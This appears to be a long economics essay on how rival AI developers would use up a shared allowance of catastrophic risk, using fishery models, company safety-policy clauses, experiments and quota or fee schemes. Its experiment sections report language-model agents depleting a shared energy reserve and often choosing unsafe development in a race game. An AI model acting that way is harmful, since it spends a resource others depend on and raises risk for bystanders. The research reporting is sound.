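Fishery economists have asked a similar question about stocks that may suddenly collapse. *Optimal management with potential regime shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2011) studies a manager with no rivals. The manager's response to this risk depends on what the collapse does and whether keeping a larger stock makes it less likely.

| | Manager cannot affect the risk | A larger stock lowers the risk |
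|---|---|---|
| The stock disappears | Heavier use | Either heavier or lighter use |
| The stock survives but grows more slowly | No change | Lighter use |

If the manager can't affect the risk that the stock will disappear, that risk acts like a higher discount rate and gives the manager less reason to save fish. If a larger stock lowers the risk, the manager also has a reason to catch less, and either motive may be stronger. Polasky and colleagues find a clear case for precaution only when the stock would survive in a poorer state, so that the saved fish keep their value.

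An AI developer can't control the danger that others create. Like the risk of running out of money, that danger makes the developer draw on the allowance faster. In the running example, each developer draws 5% of the remaining allowance a year. A reckless project abroad with a 5% chance each year of ending all future benefits would double that to 10%. The more rivals there are, the larger the part of the total danger that each developer can't control.

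Rivals do not always overuse a shared resource. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterize all the Markov perfect equilibria of games like Levhari and Mirman's and give an example in which the players use less than a planner would. This could happen if, for instance, every player expected the others to strip the resource once the stock fell below a certain level, because each would then have reason to keep the stock well above that level. Dutta and Sundaram also prove that the players' payoffs always fall short of the best possible, so slow use does not show that rivals are managing a resource well.

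A collapse threshold can restrain rivals in much the same way. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017) models a resource that replenishes fully after each use but collapses forever if total use exceeds a threshold. In a simple case, three users share a resource of 100 units a year, the known threshold is 60, and each unit is worth 1. If each user takes 20 units a year, the resource survives, and with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 each user's share is worth 400. A user that broke the limit could take at most the 60 units the others leave that year, and would get nothing in later years. No user therefore gains by breaking the limit, even without any agreement or punishment.

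However, if two users grab everything, the third gains nothing by holding back, so a rush is also an equilibrium. If the threshold is below about 14 units, the safe share is worth so little that a user gains more from a single large grab, even when the others hold back.

These calculations assume that everyone knows where the threshold lies. In Diekert's model, users may not know its location, and then they can find out whether a higher level is safe only by trying it. AI developers have no agreed measure of how far they are from any such threshold, so each can believe that its next step is still safe.

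## What happens when the allowance runs out

Unlike a fleet that has caught the last fish, a developer that has used up a risk allowance can still train and release another model, so the limit holds only if some authority enforces it. The results so far assumed a *hard cap*, a limit that ends all draws when the allowance is gone. Under a *soft cap*, the authority raises or ignores the limit at that point.

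### If the cap holds

In the running example, rivalry under a hard cap leaves the total probability of catastrophe at 1% but doubles the part created in the first ten years, from 0.39% to 0.78%.

Rivalry also changes each developer's share of the allowance. If a fourth developer enters in year 10 and all four draw equal amounts from then on, the newcomer eventually uses 15% of the original allowance on the planner's path. Under rivalry it uses less than 6%, while each of the three incumbents uses 31%.

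Later systems may be more valuable than today's, and they need part of the allowance too. For example, a system that would help cure major diseases might create 0.002 of hazard, about a fifth of the allowance. On the planner's path, enough of the allowance remains to release it at any time in the first 32 years, but under rivalry only in the first 11. The fish-war model understates this loss because it assumes that developers can always make do with a smaller draw.

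### Why earlier risk costs more

A catastrophe in year 5 does more damage than one in year 25, because the twenty years in between are also lost. In the running example, if a catastrophe occurs, it comes on average in year 20 on the planner's path and in about year 7 under rivalry.

To put a cost on the difference, suppose that society discounts the future at a rate δ, so a catastrophe t years away counts exp(−δt) times as much as one today. If n rivals use up the allowance S₀ at the rate nρ, their whole schedule of draws is as bad as an immediate hazard of

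S₀ × nρ/(nρ + δ)

Setting n = 1 gives the planner's path. When δ is 5%, the planner's schedule is as bad as an immediate risk of 0.5% and the rivals' schedule is as bad as one of 0.75%, so rivalry makes the same total risk 50% worse. When δ is 1%, the figures are 0.84% and 0.94%. For people who care mainly about the very distant future, the total risk matters much more than its timing.

Early draws have another disadvantage, even without discounting, because society cannot reverse them if it learns something new. Suppose evaluators discover in year 10 that every draw carried twice the hazard they had estimated. On the planner's path, developers would by then have created a 0.79% true probability of catastrophe, so an authority could still keep the total to 1%. Under rivalry, they would already have created a 1.55% probability, which exceeds that limit.

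Using the allowance earlier also brings the benefits of AI sooner. The planner's path reflects these benefits for developers, but the model leaves out what customers gain from having better systems sooner.

### If developers expect the limit to rise

Under a soft cap, rivalry can increase the total risk even if nobody expects the cap to be raised. If an authority restores the full allowance each time 90% of it is gone, the planner triggers the first restoration after 46 years. Three rivals trigger three restorations in the same period, creating a 2.7% probability of catastrophe instead of 0.9%.

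If developers expect the allowance to increase, they also have less reason to save. In a two-year example, three developers share the 1% allowance, divided into 12 equal units. Their benefit is logarithmic and they don't discount the future. In year 2, they each take an equal share of whatever is available.

With a hard cap, a planner would draw 6 of the 12 units each year. If each of the three rivals draws c units in year 1, R = 12 − 3c units are left for year 2. One more unit is worth 1/c to a rival now and 1/R if the rival leaves it for year 2. Setting these equal gives c = 3, so the rivals draw 9 units in year 1 and leave 3.

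Now suppose the developers believe that, with probability q, the authority will top up the pool to 6 units in year 2. A saved unit is useful only if the top-up does not happen, so its value falls to (1 − q)/R. Each rival then draws 12/(4 − q) units in year 1.

| Expected chance of a top-up | Drawn in year 1 | Left for year 2 | Two-year total if the authority refuses | Two-year total if it tops up the pool |
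|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 50% | 10.3 | 1.7 | 12 | 16.3 |
| 100% | 12 | 0 | 12 | 18 |

A total of 18 units is a 1.5% probability of catastrophe. A single developer that owned the whole allowance would also use all 12 units in year 1 if it were certain that the allowance would be topped up. Giving each developer its own share can therefore end the race between them and still leave a soft cap ineffective.

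In the running example, if there were a 10% chance each year that the authority would restore the allowance to a fixed level, however much remained, the effect would be the same as adding ten percentage points to each developer's discount rate. Each developer would draw 15% of the remaining allowance a year instead of 5%, and half would be gone in 1.5 years instead of 4.6. If the authority instead multiplied the remaining allowance by a fixed factor, whatever developers had saved would grow as well, and those with logarithmic benefit wouldn't change the share they draw. Total risk would still rise, but developers would have no extra reason to use up the allowance before the increase.

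Rivalry also makes it harder for an authority to refuse to increase the allowance. The value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the allowance that remains. By year 20, rivals have 5% left, compared with 37% on the planner's path, so they would gain 7.4 times as much from a small increase and have much more reason to lobby for one.

### Limits that companies set themselves

No law caps the total risk, so the closest limits are the companies' own safety policies, which they can rewrite. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 rewrite, one critic called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

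When a company revises a limit that its models are approaching, it does not necessarily relax the limit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The company also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

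Companies sometimes hold back without any outside cap. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a company can still use part of a risk allowance through training and internal use while releases are paused, and it can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for laws that would include speed limits on AI development. Such laws would limit how fast companies use the allowance, but not necessarily how much they use in total.

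### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some company policies set a limit that depends on what competitors do, because they consider *marginal risk*, the risk that one developer adds to what its rivals already create. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published policies considered marginal risk, explicitly or implicitly. The six came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper did not list the other seven policies, which came from Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, Shanghai AI Lab and xAI.

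The wording differs considerably:

- OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in September 2026. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company must first confirm that the danger has changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.
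- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, no longer has a clause about lowering safeguards to match a rival. It does allow the company to argue that its own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.
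- Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allows it to adjust security levels if "a model does not possess capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security.
- Meta's framework of February 2025 treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

In December 2025, the evaluation group METR listed the Google DeepMind and Meta versions as current in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

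Meta's test can fail when two companies have equally dangerous models. If either model is enough for an attack, the attack could happen without the other, so neither model is critical under the test.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. Its first policy, in 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. From October 2024, the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close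 race against a competitor with weak protections, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The policy also requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 risk report covered both absolute and marginal risk. An allowance would require the absolute figure, because marginal figures do not always add up to the total.

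### When matching a rival adds risk

Relaxing safeguards to match a rival leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three: attackers must know about the weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use a system with weak safeguards.

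Suppose that three companies' systems would each create a hazard of 0.002 a year without safeguards. One company's safeguards prevent half of that, and the other two companies' prevent 90%. Together the three create a hazard of 0.0014 a year, so the 1% allowance lasts 7.2 years. If the two careful companies relax their safeguards until they prevent only 55%, they still prevent more than their rival does, but the total hazard doubles to 0.0028 a year and the allowance lasts 3.6 years. The total would stay the same only if all the danger came from attackers who would choose the weakest system anyway.

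OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would rule out this change, but a company can't easily check whether it meets that condition. According to Williams and colleagues, the company would have to assess the rival's model and safeguards, some of which may be secret, and estimate the effect on total risk. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

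### How small steps raise the baseline

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a standard fixed at a past date from an assessment of what a new model adds. A fixed baseline might be the technology available in 2023, while a moving one includes the most dangerous models already released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

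The AI researcher David Krueger has criticized the moving baseline. If ten companies each increase risk by 1% in a month, Krueger argues, the total rises by 10%. If each company measures its 1% against a total that includes the others' latest additions, the total rises by 10.5% a month and more than triples within a year, even though each of the 120 steps passes a test that allows increases of up to 1%. A company can also pass the test by dividing a large step into several smaller ones. Williams and colleagues describe this gradual build-up as a "boiling frog" effect. An allowance avoids the problem because it measures every increase from the same starting point.

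### How much risk one more developer adds

Krueger also pointed out that there are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. On a simple calculation, one developer's marginal risk would then be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total risk of human extinction is unacceptable, Krueger doubts that a third or a tenth of it would be acceptable from one developer.

One reply was that an additional developer may add much less than that. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI determines the outcome because, if safe, it prevents dangerous ones from arising. It has only a 10% chance of being safe.

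| Developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds little risk because someone would probably have built the AI anyway. Krueger accepted that the simple calculation was too naive but noted that it is more accurate when risks are small. If each developer had only a 1% chance of building the AI, the third would add 0.88 percentage points to a total risk of 2.67%, almost exactly a third. With a total allowance of 1%, the overlap between their risks is small enough to ignore if developers fail independently.

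At high levels of risk, the reply correctly describes the effect of one developer's withdrawal, but it does not show that each developer is responsible for only a small part of the danger. With three developers, each one's marginal risk is 2.88 percentage points. These add up to 8.64 points, although together the developers create a risk of 89.28%. An authority that charged each developer only for its marginal risk would leave more than 80 points uncharged. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway.

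The reply also assumes that the other developers won't change their behavior. Krueger notes that a new competitor may encourage everyone to take more risk, as it does in Gan's model. In that case, the newcomer's true marginal risk includes the extra danger its rivals create in response.

### When failures share a cause

Developers use similar technology, so the same flaw could affect all their systems. The next table gives the probability of at least one catastrophe if each developer's system has about a 1% chance of causing one.

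| Relation between failures | 1 developer | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the hazard comes from one shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Half comes from a shared flaw, half is independent | 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| All the hazard is independent | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Independent, plus 0.001 of hazard for each pair of systems | 1% | 3.3% | 13.5% |

If all the hazard comes from one shared flaw, a second developer adds nothing to the probability of catastrophe, and the reply to Krueger is right even when risks are small. But one developer also can't lower that probability by holding back alone, because its rivals' systems still have the same flaw. The last row represents systems that make each other more dangerous. Williams and colleagues give the example of escaped AI models that exchange code and strategies. Ten developers form 45 pairs, so even a small interaction within each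 pair adds a lot of risk.

Shared flaws also make it harder to decide how much of the allowance each developer has used. If ten developers had exactly the same flaw and an authority counted the full 1% against each of them, it would record ten times the actual risk. If it counted the 1% against only the first developer, the others could use the same flawed method with nothing counted against them, so every developer would have a reason to let someone else go first. Dividing the 1% equally would make the total correct, but each developer's share would then depend on how many others used the method.

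## How people and AI agents behave in shared-resource experiments

The models so far assume that each developer chooses its best draw, given what its rivals do. Laboratory experiments show how closely people and AI agents match this assumption. No published experiment appears to have used an allowance of catastrophic risk, so the nearest evidence comes from games in which players share an imaginary stock of water or electricity, or race to develop a technology.

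### A stock that never refills

Most experiments use a stock that regrows. The closest match to a risk allowance is the fixed stock in *Governing a Groundwater Commons* (Gardner, Moore and Walker, 1997), which is modeled on an aquifer without recharge. Economics students at Indiana University ordered tokens in each round and kept their earnings in cash. A student who ordered x tokens earned 220x − 5x² cents before costs, and each token anyone ordered raised the price of later tokens by a cent. After about 220 tokens, further orders were unprofitable.

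Groups of ten had up to ten rounds, and groups of five had up to twenty. In both cases a planner would have each student order two tokens a round, which would earn the group $219. The next table compares this benchmark and the equilibrium with the average of three sessions for each group size.

| | Ten players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| Stock used in round 1, planner | 9% | 5% |
| Stock used in round 1, equilibrium | 63% | 36% |
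| Stock used in round 1, students | 75% | 39% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum, equilibrium | 59% | 62% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum, students | 30% | 44% |

The students used the stock far faster than a planner would, and halving the number of players roughly halved the share they took in the first round. Both results agree with the allowance model but don't confirm its exact multiples, because returns in this game diminish slowly at first. Going from two tokens to four lowers the value of another token by only 10%. With ten players and returns this flat, the earlier formulas predict a rush rather than a steady percentage.

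The students also did worse than the equilibrium. In the ten-player groups, a third of the first-round orders were for 22 tokens or more. A student with 22 tokens gains nothing from another, even a free one, so these students acted as if the price did not matter. Their haste came partly from rivalry and partly from poor calculation.

In three further sessions, each of ten students could order at most 25 tokens over the whole game. Average earnings rose from 30% to 54% of the maximum. In theory, the limit should have had no effect, because players in equilibrium use only 22 tokens each and the ten quotas together exceeded the useful stock. Even a loose quota can help if some users take more than is good for them.

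### Cooperation in a growing stock

Users of a shared stock could do better than the Markov perfect equilibrium if each limited their use only as long as the others did. Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, tested whether people do this. Pairs of players shared a growing stock, as in the fish-war model, but chose from at most three amounts to take. Threats to retaliate could have supported the efficient outcome, but players found it hard to cooperate even when they had a lot to gain. The most common behavior fitted equilibrium strategies that depend only on the current stock, although fewer players behaved this way as the gains from cooperation grew.

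This supports using the Markov perfect equilibrium as the benchmark for rivalry. It also gives some reason to doubt that companies would arrive on their own at the threats that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The fixed-percentage rule is less certain. The theory of continuous-time games allows many equilibria, so it doesn't settle which one people will choose. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of players harvested in continuous time and ended up at several different stock levels. Their strategies had only some of the features that equilibrium theory predicts. Players who used simple rules of thumb kept the stock about as high as the best equilibrium would, while those who used aggressive strategies were sensitive to the size of the starting stock.

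Restraint is easier in shared-resource experiments when the resource regrows. According to the model in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, users preserve a stock indefinitely if it regrows fast enough and deplete it otherwise. Laboratory tests indicated that, to preserve the stock, groups needed both favorable growth and enough members willing to follow a costly rule. A risk allowance does not regrow, so successes with renewable stocks probably make cooperation among AI developers look easier than it would be.

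### When use can destroy the resource

In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied groups of eight players who shared a resource. The more a group used in a round, the more likely the resource was to be destroyed. The players did not hold back despite this risk. When equilibrium play carried a substantial chance of destruction, they lost the resource in every case, usually quickly.

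*Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction*, a follow-up, describes a version of the experiment with a "safe zone": total use below a certain level carried no risk. Staying in the zone was an equilibrium and would have earned players nearly the maximum, but players did not settle on it. Diekert's model of collapse thresholds likewise allows for both restraint and a rush to use the resource.

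*Potential Disasters can Turn the Tragedy into Success* (Lindahl, Crépin and Schill, 2016) reports a more hopeful result. Some groups shared a resource that regrew smoothly, while others shared one whose regrowth would drop drastically if the stock fell too low. The groups that faced a possible drop managed their resource more efficiently, even among cooperative groups, for which theory predicts no difference.

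The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning disasters into success* (2016) explains that these players could discuss how much each group member should take, although individual harvests were anonymous and nobody knew which round would be the last. Lindahl and colleagues argue that the threat made these discussions more effective, because players shared more of what they knew and committed themselves more firmly.

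The two experiments also differ in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of talking. The contrast still makes sense, because a shared danger gives each player a reason to hold back only if it can count on the others to do the same, and discussion helps players build that trust. Developers that fear a catastrophe but cannot discuss their plans may behave more like Walker and Gardner's players.

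### AI agents with a shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents a similar problem. Four copies of the same language model each played a household that produces electricity by day and needs more at night. An agent could store its own surplus, contribute to a shared reserve, cut its demand or draw from the reserve. The researchers told each agent to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce later capacity for everyone. The agents were not told to cooperate and could not communicate.

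The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and regrew fastest when half full. After using their own power, the four households together still needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round. The experiment varied how fast the reserve regrew and compared the agents with two calculated benchmarks, a planner and a group of selfish users. It had 180 runs of 24 rounds each, with ten runs for every combination of model and condition.

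The next table shows how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it regrows fastest. Zero means it never fell below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Most the reserve can regrow in a round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish users, β = 0.95 | Selfish users, β = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
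| 10 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

When the reserve could replace everything the households needed, all three models preserved it. When it could not, they overused it, and in the last row they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. This overuse was avoidable, since both the planner and selfish users with a discount factor of 0.95 sustain the reserve in every row.

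The agents therefore did worse than rivalry alone would explain. Their results resemble those of selfish users with a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.92. In the allowance model, lowering the factor from 0.95 to 0.90 would roughly double every developer's draw.

Poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth would look the same as heavy discounting of the future, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not conclude that the models actually discount this heavily. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall in the last row from 0.46 to 0.10, but did not significantly change the results for the other two models. The benchmarks are also approximate, because they assume that each user always draws, contributes and saves in fixed proportions, and that the game never ends.

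The experiment has no condition in which one agent controls all four households, so it cannot show how much of the overuse came from having rivals and how much the models would have caused without them.

### A development race with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied the other source of haste, a prize for finishing first. Pairs of people recruited online played companies that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company in front at the end won 100 units, or each company got 50 if they tied.

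The winner could lose everything it had earned, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe. A winner that had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of this loss, depending on the group.

These rules make even a small lead valuable. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one chooses Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize, and its expected payoff is 99 units even when the maximum risk is 90%.

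The analysis covered 338 participants. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no significant effect on how often they chose Unsafe, and neither did their risk tolerance, as measured in a separate test. The experimenters had planned both comparisons in advance. In later, exploratory analyses, players who were level with the rival and had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

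The evidence that players choose Unsafe more often when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with odds of choosing Unsafe that were about a quarter lower. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. These associations do not establish that one move caused the next.

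### The same race with AI models

AI models differ much more from one another in this race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 sequences of play from seven models with 340 from people. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

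The theoretical benchmark is an evolutionary model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. The next table compares its predictions with how three AI models played over whole races.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
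| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Neither people nor these models showed the predicted steep drop in Unsafe play between 60% and 90%. Claude Opus 5 came closer to a sharp switch. It almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, though its overall average suggests it had already switched to Safe at 60%. The evolutionary model fits people's choices best when it assumes that players respond only weakly to differences in payoff.

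A model's average can be close to the human average even when its behavior differs. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The best predictor of the next move was the rival's last move for people, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two Gemini models.

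It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Instructions that described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

### From the laboratory to AI companies

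The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the ten-player groundwater sessions, students earned between $4 and $9 each on average. Many of the students overlooked a price. An AI company is less likely to do so because it can pay analysts to study its rivals, but better analysis would not remove the strategic reason to hurry. Practice did not clearly help the students. One experienced ten-player group earned 32% of the maximum, while the two inexperienced groups earned 40% and 18%.

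The games were also short, while developers may compete for years and can observe, criticize and negotiate with one another. Lindahl and colleagues' results suggest that such contact could help. But the players bore all the harm themselves, whereas a catastrophe would also hurt people who have no part in the companies' decisions. This gives developers less reason for restraint than the players had.

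AI agents are weak stand-ins for company managers, since a change of wording can make a cautious agent reckless. Experiments with them are better evidence of how AI agents would use a shared resource if companies let them make such decisions.

The next table sets the main predictions about a shared allowance beside the experimental evidence.

| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rivals use a fixed stock faster than a planner would | Supported by Gardner and colleagues |
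| More rivals use it faster | Supported by the same experiment, with only two group sizes |
| Users respond to the current stock, not to past behavior | Partly supported by Vespa, for a growing stock |
| Three rivals with logarithmic benefit use the stock about three times as fast as a planner | Never tested |
| A prize for being first speeds up use of a shared stock | Never tested, since the race had no shared stock |
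| Users draw more if they expect someone to raise the cap | Never tested for a risk allowance |

A fairly simple experiment could test whether three rivals use up a shared stock about three times as fast as a single planner. Three players would draw from a fixed stock, each draw would earn a payoff that rises with its logarithm, and the game would have a 5% chance of ending after every round. If it lasted ten rounds, the rivals would use 77% of the stock and a planner 40%, by the yearly-step formulas. In other groups, one person would decide for all three players, which would separate the effect of rivalry from that of poor planning.

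## Dividing the allowance: quotas, permits, fees and liability

Developers use up a shared allowance quickly because their rivals can use whatever they save. A quota removes this incentive. If an authority divides the allowance S equally among n developers, each owns S/n and faces the same problem as a sole owner. With logarithmic benefit, each developer uses a fraction ρ of its own share every year, or ρS/n. Together they use ρS, the same amount a planner would choose.

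In the running example, each of the three developers would own 0.00335 of hazard. Each would start by drawing 168 millionths a year instead of 503, and the value of the game to each would rise from 41% to 100% of its value on the planner's path. The same result holds for other benefit curves, because an owner with curvature η draws ρ/η of what it owns, as the planner would. The authority therefore has to set the total and keep each developer within its share, but it does not need to know how developers value their draws or how patient they are.

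### What makes a quota secure

Unused quota must carry over from year to year, because a quota slows its owner only if the owner can save it for later. If quota expired at the end of each year, developers would use all of it, and their pace would depend on how much the authority issued.

Owners must also trust the authority not to take the quota back. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new government will cancel all quotas without compensation, each developer adds ten percentage points to its discount rate and uses 15% of its share a year. Three rivals without quotas would use up the allowance at the same rate.

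The scheme has to cover every developer. If a developer outside it uses 5% of the remaining allowance a year and the authority shrinks all the quotas to make room, the total rate of use doubles from 5% to 10% a year.

### Catch quotas in fisheries

In 1990, Canada's Pacific halibut fishery had a cap on the yearly catch and a fixed number of licensed boats but no individual shares, and the boats caught the whole amount in six days. After the government gave each boat its own quota in 1991, the season soon grew to more than seven months, and fishers could sell most of their halibut fresh instead of frozen (Grafton, Squires and Fox, 2000, *Private Property and Economic Efficiency*).

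*Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) found the same effect more widely. It compared 39 American fisheries that adopted individual or group quotas with similar fisheries that did not. On average, fishers with quotas spread their catch over a longer season.

Quotas may also protect the stock, though the evidence for this is weaker. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, examined 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had tradable individual quotas. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its previous maximum. By 2003, the collapsed fraction was about half as large among fisheries with quotas as among the others. They estimated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, 9% would have collapsed by 2003 instead of 27%.

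Governments did not choose those 121 fisheries at random. Many were in rich countries with good fishery science, and Costello and colleagues could only partly correct for such differences. Catch is also a poor measure of how many fish remain. Chu (2009) found that after managers introduced quotas for 20 stocks, biomass improved in 12 and continued to decline in 8. Essington (2010) found steadier catches and stocks from year to year under North American quota programs, but little change in their average levels.

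The largest difficulty with the comparison is that individual quotas usually come with a firm limit on the total catch, which many of the comparison fisheries lacked. The halibut case is closer to the risk allowance because the fishery had a cap both before and after individual quotas were introduced, and only the division of the catch changed. But inspectors could weigh halibut on the dock, and there is no equivalent way to measure AI risk.

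### Trade between unequal developers

Equal shares suit developers that benefit equally. If one developer gains twice as much as each of its two rivals from the same percentage increase in its draw, a planner would give it half of the allowance. Equal, non-tradable quotas would then reduce the three developers' combined benefit by as much as a permanent 6% cut in the yield of every draw. If the developer gained eight times as much as each rival, the planner would give it 80%, and the loss from equal quotas would match that from a 37% cut.

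Tradable quotas, or permits, correct this even if the authority doesn't know who benefits most. Each developer buys or sells until one more unit is worth the market price to it. Since all developers face the same price, no further trade could raise their total benefit. A permit earns nothing until its owner uses it, so developers will hold permits only if the price rises at the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the price doubles every 13.9 years.

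Permit trading also gives a company that may run out of money less reason to hurry, because its owners or creditors can sell its unused permits if it fails.

In a market with three large participants, a leader might buy permits and leave them unused to keep a rival from competing. This would slow depletion, but it could give the leader control of the industry. An authority could limit the share of permits each company may hold, though a limit of 50% would prevent the company in the second example from reaching its efficient share of 80%.

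### How the first allocation can start a rush

An authority needs time to set up quotas, and developers will try to influence the outcome while they wait. In the earlier two-year example with 12 units, three developers, logarithmic benefit and no discounting, suppose the pool is open in year 1 and the authority divides what remains at the start of year 2.

If the authority promises equal shares, each developer expects a third of the R units left after year 1. The condition is the same as in the open pool, 1/c = 1/R, so each draws 3 units in year 1. If the authority instead promises shares in proportion to year 1 draws, a larger draw also brings a larger quota. The condition becomes 5/(3c) = 1/R, and each developer draws 3.33 units.

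| How the authority divides the allowance | Drawn in year 1 | Left for year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas before year 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal quotas before year 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Auction before year 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Quotas before year 2, in proportion to year 1 draws | 10 | 2 |

Promising to auction units later neither worsens nor stops the race to use up the allowance. If each developer's benefit is logarithmic in the units it uses, it will spend the same amount at the auction however many units are for sale, so the payment gives it no new reason to hurry or wait.

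An authority that bases quotas on past use can choose a reference period that ended before anyone expected quotas, so that companies don't rush to take more risk to earn a larger one. Existing companies would find quotas based on past use easiest to accept, but the largest quotas would go to those that had taken the most risk. If every company got an equal share instead, a company could split in two to claim a second one.

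### A fee for each draw

The authority can let any developer use the shared allowance and charge a fee for each unit, instead of dividing the allowance among them. The right fee equals the value of that unit to the other developers.

1. On the planner's path, every developer's draws are proportional to the pool. A pool that is 1% larger therefore raises each developer's benefit by 0.01 a year forever, which is worth 0.01/ρ today. One unit is the fraction 1/S of the pool, so it is worth 1/(ρS) to each developer.
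2. A developer that draws the unit takes its own loss of 1/(ρS) into account but ignores the loss to the other n − 1 developers. The fee should equal that loss, (n − 1)/(ρS).
3. The developer now draws until 1/c, its benefit from one more unit, equals the fee plus its own loss. Together these are n/(ρS), so it draws c = ρS/n, as the planner would want.

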